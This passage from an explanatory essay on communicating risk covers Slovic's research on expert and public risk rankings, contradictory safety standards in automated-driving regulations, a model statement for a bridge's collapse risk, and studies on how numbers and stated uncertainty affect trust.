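The psychologist Paul Slovic, who worked on all these surveys of toxicologists, did not conclude that the public was simply wrong. In a 1987 article in Science, he compared how different groups ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, put nuclear power first, while experts put it twentieth. The experts' rankings closely followed the number of deaths each activity caused per year.

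The students and League members estimated that nuclear power killed fewer people in an ordinary year than anything else on the list. But they expected far more deaths in a disastrous year, and they saw the risk as dreadful, unfamiliar and outside the control of the people exposed to it. Slovic argued that these were legitimate concerns that experts' assessments usually omitted, and that there was "wisdom as well as error" in public attitudes.

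Some of these concerns are about safety itself. A person who worries about a disastrous year is thinking about the far end of the risk curve, which expected deaths don't show. A person who distrusts an unfamiliar technology may be allowing for epistemic uncertainty. Consent, however, affects whether the risk is acceptable, not how likely an accident is. A resident who calls a plant "unsafe" because nobody consulted the neighbors may have a fair complaint, but lowering the failure rate won't address it.

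Experts care about consent too. Only a third of the Canadian toxicologists agreed that society may impose a very small risk on people without their consent, and 55% disagreed. Most also rejected the idea that Canadians should accept some health risks to strengthen the economy. The toxicologists understood dose much better than the public did, but many still didn't think a low probability of harm justified imposing a risk.

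### Laws that mix the two senses

Confusion between absolute and relative safety extends beyond the public. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) examined the rules for self-driving cars set by Germany, Britain, the European Union and the United Nations. None of them defines "safety" or "risk" outright, so the reviewers had to infer the meaning from how each text uses the words.

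The British, EU and UN rules use the relative sense. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 defines travelling safely as travelling "to an acceptably safe standard", and requires automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The UN and EU rules require manufacturers to show that a vehicle is free of unreasonable risk. Under these rules, a risk is unreasonable if it is higher than that of a vehicle with a competent and careful driver.

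The German regulation uses both senses, and Nolte and colleagues found that its standards contradict one another:

- The authorities must revoke a permit if it becomes apparent that they can't rule out hazards to life and limb.
- To get approval for an area of operation, a vehicle must not significantly endanger people beyond the general risk that is typical of local traffic.
- The test cases must be suitable for showing that the vehicle is safer than one with a human driver.

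Suppose a fleet in Germany matched Waymo's American record of 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. It would easily pass the second and third standards. It would fail the first if that standard were read literally, because nobody can rule out hazards from cars that still have injury crashes. No human driver could pass that standard either. German courts would probably not read it so literally, but a manufacturer has to design its cars before a court decides.

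The claim that a car is "safer than a human driver" doesn't mean much unless it specifies which drivers. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in general, some of whom are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The British, EU and UN rules compare a vehicle with a careful and competent driver, who presumably crashes less often. A car that is 10% better than the average driver could therefore meet the third German standard and still fail the British one.

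### What to say instead of "it is safe"

People who announce a verdict can prevent much of this confusion by giving seven pieces of information: the use that the verdict covers, the harm, its rate, the exposure, the confidence in the estimate, the risk limit and who set it. The county might otherwise say only that "the bridge is safe". With the figures used for it so far, and a limit of 1 in 10,000 per year, it could instead say:

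> The bridge will stay open to cars and trucks within the posted weight limit. Our engineer estimates that it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of collapsing in any year. The true risk could be higher, because nobody has inspected the cables inside their casing. The county's bridges have had no collapses in 20,000 bridge-years, but that record alone does not rule out a yearly risk as high as 1 in 6,700. The county council has decided to close any bridge if the engineer's best estimate of its yearly risk of collapse is above 1 in 10,000. This decision does not cover people walking underneath, who are at risk from falling masonry.

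A driver who thinks the council's limit is too loose can now object to it, and an engineer who suspects rust can object to the estimate. Readers can also see from the statement that the council compares its limit with the best estimate, not the upper bound.

The exposure should suit the listener's decision. The council decides about a whole bridge for a whole year, so it needs the figure of 1 in 100,000. A driver deciding whether to cross needs to know their own risk of dying. If a million people cross each year and a collapse would kill twenty of them, that risk is about 1 in 5 billion per crossing, or 1 in 10 million a year for someone who crosses 500 times. All three figures are correct, but an official who compared the risk per crossing with a yearly limit would make almost any bridge look safe.

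If an expert gives a single figure without saying how confident they are in it, readers may not see how much other experts disagree. When Slovic and colleagues asked the Canadian toxicologists whether experts can accurately estimate the health risks from chemicals in the environment, only 43% said yes. They also gave the toxicologists the results of four animal studies of one chemical and asked how strong the evidence in each study was that the chemical caused cancer. Only eight people gave the same four answers as the official American panel.

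Leaving out who set the limit and why can be just as misleading, especially when the limit reflects what industry could achieve, as the American benzene limit does. Sometimes there is nothing to report under one of the seven headings. A company that can't estimate how often its chatbot will cause serious harm can still say which harms it tested for, what it found, and that it doesn't know the rate.

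### Do numbers and stated uncertainty help?

Numbers usually give people a better idea of a risk than words do. In 2004, the researchers Peter Knapp, Theo Raynor and Dianne Berry told heart patients about possible side effects of their medicine, using either a number or the word that European regulators recommend. Patients told that constipation was "common", which officially means a chance of 1 to 10%, estimated the chance at 34% on average, while those given a number estimated it at 8%. For pancreatitis, which was "rare", officially a chance of at most 0.1%, the average estimates were 18% and 2%, so even the patients given a number greatly overestimated the risk.

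Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found that people's trust in numbers and their source fell only slightly when they were told the numbers were uncertain. Officials sometimes fear a much larger loss of trust. The five experiments, published in 2020, involved 5,780 people, who read a fact such as the unemployment rate with or without some indication of uncertainty. One experiment used an article on the BBC News website. Participants noticed the uncertainty, but most of the fall in trust came from vague wording, such as saying that the true figure could be higher or lower. A numerical range reduced trust little or not at all. For the bridge, this suggests that the county should give the figure of 1 in 6,700 instead of only saying that "some uncertainty remains". But people might react more strongly to uncertainty about a bridge, because an error there could endanger their lives, unlike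 an error in the unemployment rate.

John Kerr and colleagues came closer to that case in 2022, when they gave British participants one of two messages about nuclear power. One was written to persuade, and the other set out the risks and benefits, the uncertainties, and the quality of the evidence. Participants found the balanced message more trustworthy on average, especially if they had started out neutral or opposed to nuclear power. However, those who read the persuasive message ended up more supportive of nuclear power than those who read the balanced one. An official who wants people to understand a risk therefore has good reason to report it fully, but one who mainly wants their approval may still prefer to tell them that the plant is safe.
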